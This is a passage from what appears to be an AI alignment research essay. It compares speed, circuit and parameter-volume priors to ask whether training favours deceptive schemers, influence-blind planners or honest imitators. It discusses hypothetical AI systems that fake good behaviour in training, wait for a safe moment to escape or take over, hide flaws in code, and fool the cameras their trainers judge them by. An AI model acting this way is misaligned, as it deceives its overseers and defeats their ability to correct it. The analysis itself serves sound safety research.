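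The comparison with the simple deceptive planner does depend on the balance. Let G be the stored routine, c(G) its length in bits, and t(find G) the number of steps needed to work out the same information from scratch. An exchange rate g converts bits into an equivalent number of steps. The simple deceptive planner can win only if

g(c(G)) > t(find G),

that is, only if storing the routine costs more than rediscovering it on every input. The post prints this inequality the other way round, but its argument needs this direction. If the routine takes 20 bits and rediscovering it takes 100 steps, storing it is cheaper as long as a bit counts for fewer than five steps. The condition leaves out several smaller costs, such as the time the deceptive planner spends planning for the outside world, all of which favour the honest planner.

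The post gives an openly intuitive argument that using a stored fact is usually faster than rediscovering it by search, since a search has to consider several wrong candidates first. In computer chess, matching what a few years of human work on better search rules can achieve takes an exponential increase in computing power. A commenter objected that a competent planner would find out what training rewards during its normal search, with almost no extra computation. The author replied that an honest planner could then do the same instead of storing the information, so the deceptive one would still gain no advantage.

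Developers could strengthen the penalty by allowing only a few passes through the network per action and adding more if performance is poor. At each limit, training searches for the simplest program that can do the task in the time allowed. Since the honest planner needs less time, it should succeed at a limit still too low for the deceptive one. The argument does not cover a planner that acquires another goal early in training and then protects it, because in that case the order of learning matters more than the prior.

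The argument also has little bearing on influence-blindness, because an agent can manipulate the people who judge it without the extra computation the argument identifies. That computation is the reasoning from another goal to the training goal, which the same-goal full planner never has to do. This planner is in fact the argument's model of honesty. A commenter described an agent that is trained to keep diamonds safe, learns that its trainers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras when it can. The author agreed that the argument does not apply to this agent, since it is not secretly pursuing some other objective.

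### Counting steps for a planner that ignores its influence

Comparing the running times of the link-cutting planner and the same-goal full planner requires knowing how much time each spends modelling people. In an invented example, predicting the physical effects of each candidate action takes 1 step, and simulating the human's response to it takes 10. The link-cutting planner takes 70 steps, once per input, to tag the agents and average over the prior.

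The same-goal full planner simulates the human again for every candidate action, because the response might depend on the action. With n candidates, it takes n(1 + 10) = 11n steps. In the link-cutting planner's edited model, the response is the same whatever the planner does, so it computes only one average and takes 70 + n steps in total. The two planners are equally fast when 70 + n = 11n, at n = 7. The direct imitator simulates the human once. The other-goal full planner does the same search as the same-goal planner and takes another 200 steps to work out what training rewards.

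| Candidate | Steps for n actions | n = 2 | n = 7 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Link-cutting planner | 70 + n | 72 | 77 | 120 |
| Same-goal full planner | 11n | 22 | 77 | 550 |
| Other-goal full planner | 11n + 200 | 222 | 277 | 750 |

The link-cutting planner has the longest description of the four, but it is much faster than either full planner when there are many actions to compare. If developers started with a very low limit on steps and raised it gradually, the direct imitator would be the first to fit.

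Some of this ranking does not depend on the exact numbers. The direct imitator is faster than the same-goal planner because both must simulate the human at least once and the imitator does nothing else. The other-goal planner is slower than the same-goal planner by however long its extra reasoning takes. The link-cutting planner's place in the ranking is less certain, for two reasons.

Averaging may be slow. The exact average, Σ π(a′) · P(h | a′), includes the human's response to every action that has nonzero probability under the prior. If all n candidates do, the simulations alone take 10n steps, and the link-cutting planner is slower than the same-goal planner for every n. The figure of 70 steps depends on a shortcut, such as 20 steps for tagging and 50 for simulating the responses to five sampled actions.

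The full planner may also have a shortcut. On fixed records, the system's action doesn't affect the human's response, so a planner that recalculates only what its action can change would simulate the human once and finish in 10 + n steps, or 60 steps for 50 actions. Even if it first had to check that the response was fixed, it would beat the link-cutting planner as long as the check took fewer than 60 steps. A full planner can't use this shortcut when people do react, but then the two planners may choose different outputs, and training may select between them on accuracy before speed matters.

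Planning over several rounds could widen the gap. LCDT also cuts the links to the planner's own later decisions, so with 50 actions in each of three rounds, an LCDT planner compares 50 actions at a time. A full planner that compared every sequence would have 125,000 to consider, though it could treat the rounds separately if nothing carried over between them.

Penalising the maximum running time instead of the average can also reverse the result. Suppose that 97% of inputs offer 5 actions and 3% offer 50, for an average of 6.35. The same-goal planner then takes about 70 steps on average and the link-cutting planner about 76, so an average-case penalty favours the same-goal planner. A penalty on the slowest input favours the link-cutting planner, because it takes 120 steps when there are 50 actions, while the same-goal planner takes 550.

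### How much time scheming takes

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer may need. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its later goal, and it has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith compares this to spying on the Manhattan Project, where a spy could act exactly like a loyal employee unless he also committed sabotage. He thinks deciding to play along is plausibly easy, but recognising a safe moment to escape could be hard if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it.

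Carlsmith's rough estimate covers only the decision to play along. He assumes that a network with 1,000 layers performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input, and that the decision takes at least ten of them, during which the model does no work on the task. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the available computation. By his earlier estimate, representing a more complicated goal takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, but he thinks both differences could easily be insignificant compared with such choices as when to stop training.

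With 50 actions, the other-goal planner's 200 extra steps are over a quarter of its total, so the invented step counts are much less favourable to it than Carlsmith's estimate. A full planner without a shortcut has to model human responses again for every action it considers. If networks search in this way, running time could matter much more for influence-blindness than for the choice between two goals. If they consider only a handful of actions, modelling human responses adds few steps, and speed may favour the full planner.

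### Fast searches and slow results

A speed penalty applies to the whole network, but the network may itself search for an algorithm to use on the task. Hubinger argues that the fastest such search stops at an algorithm that is easy to find, usually a simple one, rather than looking for the fastest. Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, makes the same point about programming, where the fastest way to write a program need not produce a fast program. If an inner search favours short algorithms, the procedures rank as they do by description length, with the link-cutting planner last.

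The first of two replies Carauleanu considers is that the fastest network would never search, because it could look up every answer in a table. In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano basically agreed that a table is always faster if the program can read the part it needs without reading the rest. But the table grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while Carauleanu expects the description of a learning algorithm to grow only logarithmically. A prior that penalises description length as well as running time may therefore favour the learning algorithm once there are enough tasks.

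The second reply is that the penalty may also affect the inner search. Training adjusts the weights that implement the search, so if the search returns slow algorithms and the loss includes their running time, training will tend to change the search. Hubinger adds that simplicity priors may have the same problem, since the simplest search algorithm won't necessarily select algorithms by the same measure of simplicity.

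He considers inner search most plausible in models trained to solve complex learning problems. It is less likely when the task is to imitate a familiar person from records, because a system with a good model of that person can use that model directly.

### Speed penalties and generalisation

Hubinger also objects that a strong speed penalty may hurt performance. His evidence is double descent, an observed pattern in which performance on new data first improves as networks get larger, then worsens, then improves again. Performance is very bad at the size where a network can only just fit all its training data, and the second improvement comes beyond that size. If smaller networks count as faster, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one of that size.

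But a smaller network does not always run faster. A commenter pointed out that double-descent experiments vary the width of a network, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger similarly replied that the objection works against penalising total computation, but that a penalty on depth could be compatible with good performance, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that a moderate penalty would do little harm and would let developers train on more examples for the same budget.

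A more basic problem is that an extreme speed penalty favours a table of the training examples, which is useless for anything new. Penalising length as well helps. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant of the speed prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time. This ideal predictor averages over all programs, so the result shows that a speed prior can generalise well, but not that a speed-penalised network will.

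One of Hubinger's examples suggests a different route to influence-blindness. A system is trained to predict the motion of spheres in a box, using data in which most spheres collide only with their near neighbours. A short program would apply one general rule to every pair of spheres, while a faster program would check only neighbours and fail once the spheres mixed.

Like the collisions between distant spheres in Hubinger's example, a person's reaction to the system's output never appears in fixed records, so a program that doesn't calculate it runs faster and loses no accuracy. This is a reason to expect selection for speed to favour influence-blindness, even without LCDT's tagging or averaging. The blindness may be fragile, however. Hubinger notes that sufficiently varied data would teach the system about distant collisions, and training with people who react to its outputs could likewise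 teach it to predict those reactions and use them.

### Memory

The speed-plus-simplicity argument depends on the other-goal planner repeating its reasoning on every input. If the planner can remember its conclusion, the reasoning time per input almost disappears. For example, 200 steps of reasoning spread over 1,000 inputs average 0.2 steps per input, plus the time for a lookup. Hubinger raises this objection, and the post accepts that speed priors stop making sense for a network with memory that is separate from its weights and persists between training episodes. It recommends designing AI systems without such memory.

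A network could also store the conclusion, "do well in training", in its weights, but Carlsmith notes that this might take up the same sort of space as storing a goal. The planner would then lose some of its advantage in length. Training might even keep the stored conclusion and remove the original goal, which would no longer be needed to produce good behaviour.

Memory has less effect on the gap in running time between the link-cutting planner and the same-goal planner. A stored list of agents could let the link-cutting planner skip the 20 steps of tagging. But a person's response depends on the situation, so neither planner can reuse many of its simulations when the inputs vary.

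### What counts as a step

The number of steps a program takes depends on the machine that runs it. Schmidhuber defines his prior on a machine with several work tapes, because a machine with only one can need up to the square of the number of steps. A change of machine may also slow some programs more than others. If it squared the link-cutting planner's 120 steps to 14,400 and left the same-goal planner's at 550, the link-cutting planner would become the slower of the two. In his comments on Carauleanu's post, Christiano said that a precise definition of "fastest" requires a much more careful choice of the model of computation.

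An ordinary neural network passes every input through the same layers, so it takes about the same time whatever procedure its weights implement. A procedure with fewer steps may leave room for other calculations, but it doesn't finish sooner. To penalise running time directly, developers need a network that can stop at different points. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* describes two such designs. One lets the network make repeated passes over a task and penalises it for using more passes, and the other adds output layers partway through so it can answer early.

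A commenter on the speed-plus-simplicity post proposed weighting the output of each pass by the probability that the network stops there. The author doubted that this would enforce a speed prior, because later passes could produce larger outputs to make up for their smaller weights.

Networks also do many calculations at once. If a network evaluates all 50 actions in parallel, the same-goal planner needs only 11 sequential steps, apart from choosing the best action at the end. The link-cutting planner needs 31: 20 for tagging, 10 to simulate its five sampled responses in parallel and 1 for the physical effects. This makes it the slower planner, although it still does less total work, with 120 steps against the same-goal planner's 550. Whether total work or the number of sequential steps matters more depends on the network's width and depth.

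## Circuit size and depth: what a network of fixed shape can fit

A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never loop back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Each gate runs only once per input, so a circuit needs another copy of the gates each time it repeats a calculation, whereas a program can store the instructions once and reuse them.

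Suppose a planner wants to try 50 messages on a simulated person, and one simulation takes 1,000 gates in 10 layers. A program that runs all 50 simulations is hardly longer than a program that runs one, though it takes 50 times as long on a machine that does one thing at a time. A circuit needs 50,000 gates for the simulations, but they can run side by side, so together they still take only 10 layers. If one gate can compare two scores, finding the best of the 50 adds six layers, one for each round of a knockout tournament.

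Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate a depth of 9 for a small neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by weights and applies a simple function to the results, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds of pairs and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3. They define a function's depth as that of the shallowest circuit of manageable size that computes it, which avoids arguments over what counts as a layer. But this definition gives all four candidates the same depth on fixed records, so, as with description length, the comparison has to keep each procedure's own steps.

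### Counting gates

A circuit can be described by listing its gates. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, ten bits are enough to name each of a gate's two inputs, and four bits pick one of the sixteen possible two-input operations, so about 24,000 bits describe the whole circuit. A small circuit therefore always has a fairly short program, but a short program may need an enormous circuit. *Musings on the Speed Prior* counts this built-in preference for simplicity as an advantage, because it lets circuit size serve as a prior with nothing to tune. Running time alone cannot serve as a prior, because one can always append code that never runs. Infinitely many programs therefore finish within a given number of steps, and something else has to divide the probability among them.

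Circuit size also resembles running time on the slowest input, because a circuit contains all its gates even when a particular input doesn't need them. If each step takes the same number of gates, the relative sizes of the four circuits match the invented step counts for 50 actions, from 10 for the direct imitator to 750 for the other-goal full planner, even if most inputs offer only five actions.

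A circuit can reuse a result, however, because one gate's output can feed many others. The same-goal full planner's shortcut on fixed records, simulating the person once for all 50 actions, therefore works here too and cuts its circuit from 550 units to 60. A program could check whether the person will react and skip 49 simulations if not, but a circuit must contain all 50 copies of the human model to be able to simulate a reaction to each action. Shrinking the circuit to 60 units makes the planner influence-blind, because with no wires from the candidate actions to the human model, it would ignore the reactions of people who do react.

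Leaving out a causal link makes a circuit smaller, because the link consists of wires and gates, whereas under description length cutting a link took an extra instruction. The reduction is smaller if other parts of the network use the same human model with the link intact, because the planner then has to supply some neutral input in place of its action.

### The debate over minimal circuits

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for a system that pursues its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so serves them. One of his examples, the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy, is very close to the imitation task. He suspected not. If a daemon has to work out whether to predict well, a circuit with the answer "yes" built in needs fewer gates and cannot reach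 a different answer.

He had no proof and no good definition of a daemon. The parts of a circuit may also be tangled together, in the extreme case by cryptography, so that no efficient method could turn a daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same job. One commenter replied that the method need not be efficient, since the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists.

Christiano's shortcut turns the other-goal full planner into the same-goal full planner by removing the reasoning that leads from another goal to imitation. The same-goal planner still takes its own influence into account. Deleting the wires from the candidate actions to the human model makes it influence-blind, and deleting the search as well leaves only the direct imitator. On fixed records, neither deletion changes any output, so the same reasoning makes the direct imitator the smallest of the four. If the training data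 include people who react, deleting the wires can change the outputs, and the argument may show only that the same-goal planner is smaller than the other-goal one.

Another commenter pointed out that a small circuit can also acquire the wrong goal by storing useful subgoals, which it might keep pursuing where they no longer help. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for food and friendship because working out from scratch what leads to more descendants would take too much computation. Christiano agreed, and limited his argument to optimisers that solve the problem for the sake of something else.

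Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive if it has to do some learning of its own. He represents each task as a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with a reward at each step. The construction has four steps:

1. Assume a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score first searches for a good policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. "Classify this image according to this training data" might be such a task.
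2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks the search returns a deceptive policy.
3. Merge the tasks into one large MDP that starts in any of them and never moves from one to another.
4. A circuit reaches the required score on the merged task exactly when it reaches the required average on the set. The smallest circuit is therefore the same for both, and it behaves deceptively when the merged task starts in the bad part.

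A search can take little compute even when what it finds takes a lot, a problem that also weakened the case for speed priors. To avoid this, a preference for small circuits would have to make the circuits themselves search for small circuits. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it open.

A commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception and does not require the circuit to perform a search. The proof shows that two open questions are equivalent, one about sets of tasks and one about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, but said that the search gave a reason to believe the proof's assumptions.

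A second commenter questioned whether the smallest circuit would search at all. He or she argued that people use machine learning because they cannot write the direct solution themselves, and that the smallest circuit could contain the finished policy. Hubinger replied that stored policies eventually become larger than a learner, the same point that came up about speed priors and lookup tables. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to beat stepping downhill. The commenter agreed that a table would fail there but still expected good direct heuristics to beat learning. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also does not fully accept the proof.

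The proof works for any property, so it still holds if we replace "deceptive" with "counts its influence". If a learner inside the smallest circuit arrives at a fully consequentialist planner on one task, the smallest circuit for the merged task will contain that planner too. But the proof holds equally for "ignores its influence", so the construction favours neither kind of procedure. As with speed priors, the result depends on which procedure is easiest for the inner search to find. Imitating one familiar person requires little inner search. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has to infer from each text who is writing and why, which is closer to Hubinger's merged task.

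Hubinger and Kate Woolverton later tried to improve the circuit prior for the related problem of extracting information from a network that predicts the world. They wanted a reporter that translates the predictor's information into answers (a translator), and feared getting one that works out what a human would say (an imitator). A plain circuit prior selects the translator only if it has fewer gates. They added a term that favours reporters that depend on more of the predictor. The imitator depends only on the predictor's model of people, so the improved prior selects the translator if its extra gates number fewer than those in the rest of the predictor. If the translator took 700 gates, the imitator 500 and the rest of the predictor 300, the plain prior would select the imitator and the improved one the translator. The method still fails when the predictor is small compared with the translator.

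Little of this carries over to influence-blindness, because neither reporter searches over actions, and the plain prior penalises the imitator for simulating a human, which all four candidates here must do. Hubinger wrote in 2024 that he had also given up a larger hope, that a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models. He wrote this in an exchange with a critic who denied that such priors apply to deep learning at all.

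### Looking several exchanges ahead

Depth can rank the procedures differently from size, because it counts only steps that must follow one another. In an example with invented layer counts, a planner looks three exchanges ahead in a conversation. Simulating the person's response takes 10 layers, updating the rest of the world takes 2, and tagging the agents takes 2. The same-goal full planner has to simulate the exchanges in order, because the person's second response depends on how the first exchange went. This takes 3 × (10 + 2) = 36 layers, not counting the few needed to compare the candidates.

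The link-cutting planner treats the person's responses as averages that its present choice cannot change. If the network has stored the averages for the later exchanges in its weights, the planner simulates only the first exchange and needs 2 + 10 + 2 = 14 layers. Otherwise it must simulate all three exchanges under its prior, one after another, which takes 2 + 36 = 38 layers. The direct imitator predicts one response and needs 10 layers.

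The other-goal full planner must also work out that imitation serves its goal, which might take 10 layers. But it needs that conclusion only when it scores the simulated outcomes, so this reasoning can run in parallel with the simulation and add no depth.

| Candidate | 1 exchange | 3 exchanges | 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitator | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Link-cutting planner, averages stored | 14 | 14 | 14 |
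| Same-goal full planner | 12 | 36 | 120 |
| Link-cutting planner, averages simulated | 14 | 38 | 122 |
| Other-goal full planner | 12–22 | 36–46 | 120–130 |

Cutting the links thus saves depth only if the planner can obtain the averages without simulating them, except when the goal scores each exchange separately, as in Iterated Imitation. The later averages then add the same amount to every candidate's score, so a planner built to exploit this could leave them out. On fixed records, the full planner's output cannot affect later responses, so the full planner can stop after one exchange, at 12 layers, which makes it shallower than the link-cutting planner. Depth begins to favour blindness when people react to the output and the effects take several exchanges to unfold.

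Storing the averages takes space. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a conversation distinguish about a million situations, and forty about a trillion. A circuit can read a table of n entries at a depth of about log₂ n, so if size didn't matter, the shallowest version of every procedure would be a table of its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring that the circuit's size grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* proposed measuring the length of the wires instead. In three dimensions, a table of a million entries is about 100 entries across, so reading it would take about 100 units of time, compared with a depth of 20 gates.

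Complexity theory offers some support for the idea that full planning needs depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with problem size cannot solve planning in MDPs, although an ordinary program can do it in polynomial time. Planning is hard for these circuits because it requires choosing well at every later step. When fixed averages replace the later choices, as in LCDT, a circuit can combine the steps in pairs and then combine the pairs, so ten exchanges take four rounds. But the circuit needs a table of the odds of moving between all possible situations, which would be vast for a conversation. The theorem also concerns growing problems, so it doesn't establish whether a three-exchange plan fits into a particular network.

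### How much planning fits into one pass

In an ordinary trained network, developers fix the number of layers and weights before training starts. The network can't implement a procedure that doesn't fit within those limits, however simple it is, but a procedure that does fit isn't penalised for its depth. The limits on size and depth work differently in a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

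A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. If a text already lists 50 candidate messages, the network can run its model of the human at 50 positions at once while storing it only once. Copies at a single position have to share the network's width. If the model of the human took up a tenth of that width, at most ten copies would fit, and a planner that generated 50 candidates internally would have to spread them over several positions or drop most of them. Christiano gave weight sharing as an example of the strong simplicity prior in realistic learning methods, and thought that because of this prior his question about minimal circuits had little direct importance.

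The depth limit is harder to avoid within one pass because information moves only upwards through the layers. A result at the top can return to the bottom only as a token the model writes and then reads. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, therefore adds serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues review theoretical work in which circuits of constant or logarithmic depth can reproduce a transformer that writes no such reasoning, though the exact bound depends on the assumptions.

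Their own calculations for Google's Gemma 3 models give at most 4,490 sequential operations per pass for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, or about 2.6 times the depth for 27 times the parameters. These are upper limits because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a similar measure largely follows the number of layers across openly available models and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If depth does limit full planning inside a pass, making models bigger has so far done little to raise that limit.

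Writing down intermediate results relaxes the depth limit. A network with 30 layers to spare could not fit the 36-layer plan into one pass, but it could simulate the first exchange, write down the result and continue from there. However, text can carry only a little information at a time. If the model runs fifty simulations in parallel, it has to write out each result it will need later. The method suits a planner that follows a few promising lines. It also lets people read the plan, provided the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

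Measurements of what models can do without written reasoning also indicate that the limit matters. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete this way. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found that, with written reasoning, this length doubled every 182 days for software tasks. Without it, the doubling time is longer, between 246 and 387 days depending on the subject. Redwood Research attributes most of the improvement since GPT-4 to reasoning outside the single pass. The two trends come from different kinds of task, and some of the questions test recall, which takes little serial work. In a related measurement from December 2025, on easy maths problems, Redwood Research used a language model's estimates of how long people would take instead of timing them.

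Even so, models have kept improving at what they can do in a single pass, while depth has grown slowly. Part of the gain presumably comes from storing more answers and shortcuts in the weights, which is also how a link-cutting planner would save depth. A full planner could store shortcuts too, such as the usual outcome of a flattering reply, and could then exploit its influence without a long simulation. None of these measurements tests whether a model simulates people's reactions to its own output.

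Other architectures could remove the limit. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one token to the next, the bound on depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a transformer, it grows only with the logarithm of the length. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its maximum depth at 608,016 operations if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, which is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret them, the ratio is only 1.1. Whether people can interpret the drafts matters for oversight, but a planner can use the serial steps either way. Sheffield and colleagues expect the largest increases in depth from designs that feed a model's internal state back into it throughout a long text. Such a network could look many exchanges ahead without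 writing anything, so the depth limit would no longer favour a procedure that ignores its influence.

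## Parameter-space volume: which procedure more settings of the weights implement

Training changes only a network's weights, and many settings of those weights can produce the same function, meaning the same output for every input. A function whose settings fill a larger volume of parameter space is more likely to result from drawing weights at random, and in that sense it is simpler.

### Do program and circuit priors apply to networks?

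The case for considering only volume comes from a debate over *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). In a counting argument, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes it, a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In the version about scheming, the Xs are the many goals that would lead a model to fake good behaviour in training.

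Belrose and Pope reply with a parody argument about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the other pairs, yet the network learned to add pairs it had not seen. The number of functions of each kind therefore doesn't predict what training produces. The same objection defeats the quick argument that training favours full consequentialism because there are many ways to exploit people's reactions and only one way to ignore them.

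Hubinger answered that the parody should have counted implementations, and that a simple function has far more of them than a complicated one. One of the essay's authors replied that deep learning adjusts the weights of a single circuit whose structure, size and running time never change. Because it does not search over programs or circuits of varying length, the author argued, Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors do not apply. Hubinger said that one can easily restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. The author doubted this and asked for an example.

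A comment under the essay suggests counting how many files of a fixed size implement each program. Suppose every file is 8 million bits long. A lookup table that takes up 4 million bits leaves the other 4 million free to hold anything, so 2^4,000,000 files implement it. A program that does the same job in 8,000 bits leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^3,992,000 times as many files implement it. In general, a program that needs k bits accounts for a share 2^(−k) of all files. This is the simplicity prior again, even though all the files are the same length. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) works out a version in full, with programs of equal length and limits on running time and memory.

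So a fixed size does not rule out a preference for short descriptions, but nobody has shown that random weights favour the same functions as random programs. Bushnaq splits this question into two conjectures. The first is that a learner that averages over programs can predict about as well as any given network, allowing for the information needed to describe the network's architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a computer can simulate a network. The second is that a learner that averages over weights can predict about as well as any given program, allowing for the weights needed to build a computer. He thinks this is false in general, because some architectures cannot simulate a computer. Transformers that write out their reasoning can, but he has not managed to prove the second conjecture for them.

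If both conjectures held, moving from programs to weights would be little more than a change of programming language. Even then, we couldn't assume that the earlier rankings hold for networks, because a change of language can reorder procedures whose lengths differ by only a few dozen bits. The essay's author was therefore right that we can't infer anything about a network from a ranking by length, running time or gates until someone connects that ranking to the weights.

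### The simplicity-bias bound

Let p(w) be the probability density from which developers draw the initial weights w, and let f_w be the function that the network computes with those weights. The volume of a function f is then

P(f) = ∫ p(w) dw, taken over all w for which f_w = f.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these probabilities for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 possible functions with these inputs and output. Some appeared many times in a sample of ten billion random weight settings, which would almost certainly contain no repeats if all the functions were equally probable. The estimated probabilities spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. All the very probable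 functions had outputs that a standard compression method could shorten considerably. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

They explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The bound rules out a large volume for a complicated function, but it allows a simple function to have a small one. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, and compare a function of 30 bits with a function of 50 bits. The bound limits the probability of the first to about one in a billion and that of the second to about one in a million billion. But if the network's architecture makes the 30-bit function awkward to express, its probability might be 2^(−80), and the 50-bit function could be a billion times more probable.

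Valle Pérez and colleagues add that functions drawn at random usually lie close to the bound. The bound is therefore a good guide to what a random network will do, but not to a function chosen in advance, such as the one a link-cutting planner computes. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the only rigorous proof of the bound uses true Kolmogorov complexity instead of an estimate, and covers only sufficiently complex functions. It also points out that the bound does not explain why networks are biased, only which direction any bias must take.

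The K in this bound depends only on the function, so the bound does not reflect the internal steps that gave the four candidates different description lengths earlier.

Volume can itself serve as a description length. A function with volume 2^(−k) can be specified in k bits, using a language suited to the network in which probable functions have short names. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of weight settings that behave almost exactly like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, their estimate is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Their simplest estimator usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. A better one, which samples more heavily from directions in which the weights can move a long way, still mostly underestimates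 it. In the invented count of description lengths, making a planner influence-blind took 37 bits, or about 11 orders of magnitude. An estimator would need to be far more accurate to detect a difference of that size in a whole language model.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies how volume depends on the accuracy required. For small ε, the weights near a solution w* whose loss (average error) is within ε of the loss at w* occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

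*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For the loss w₁² + w₂², both weights must be close to zero, so the area where the loss is below a tolerance ε is proportional to ε, and λ = 1. The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. The area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first area by a factor of 10,000 but the second only by a factor of 10. Each time the tolerance is halved, specifying the solution takes about λ more bits.

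In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. It is usually smaller in neural networks, because their weights can move in many directions without changing the function. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) links a smaller λ to a shorter description length, meaning that one can compress the network further below the size one would expect from its number of weights.

The theory gives exact odds for Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and multiplies the probability of each setting by how well it predicts the data. After n examples, the total probability near a solution with average loss L is about e^(−F), where

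F = n·L + λ·ln n.

If two solutions are equally accurate, the terms in L cancel. The odds in favour of the simpler solution, which has the lower coefficient, are then n^Δλ to one, where Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. With Δλ = 2 and a million examples, those odds are 10^12 to one.

A tiny difference in accuracy can cancel these odds. The simpler solution's advantage is 2·ln(1,000,000), or about 27.6 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Spread over a million examples, this is about 0.000028 nats each. A more complex solution makes up the difference if it gives each correct answer 0.0028% more probability than the simpler one does.

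| Examples | Advantage from simplicity (nats) | Advantage from accuracy (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 2.8 | About 600 million to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 27.6 | Even |
| 10,000,000 | 32.2 | 276 | About 10^106 to 1 for the more accurate solution |

The advantage from accuracy grows in proportion to n, while the advantage from simplicity grows only in proportion to ln n. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states that the simpler solution wins as long as n/ln n is less than Δλ divided by the difference in loss. The paper is about a simple misaligned solution that beats the intended one when data are scarce, but the formula applies to any two solutions, including an influence-blind one and a fully consequentialist one.

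Counting one's influence doesn't improve accuracy on fixed records, so adding records increases the blind procedure's advantage over a full planner. If their learning coefficients differ by 2, that advantage grows from 10^12 to one at a million records to 10^18 to one at a billion. Even a few examples in which people react to the system can change the result. If the planner's loss on each of those examples is 0.3 nats lower than the blind procedure's, 92 of them among the million records are enough to cancel the advantage.

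That last calculation breaks the theory's assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, because when people react to a system, its outputs affect later examples. *Patterning* (2026) reports that Elliott and colleagues have extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where the posterior can give more weight to a simple policy than to a complex one that earns more reward. An influence-blind policy might therefore persist through some training with people who react, if it were simple enough.

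Real training is also not Bayesian. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory does not apply directly to this method. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker claim reasonable, that training reaches each low-loss region of the weights about as often as the region's volume implies, whatever it does inside the region. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates of λ in an image classifier. Since the preference for a low λ varies in strength with such settings, 10^12 is at best a rough indication of the odds in practice.

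### Which of the four candidates has more volume?

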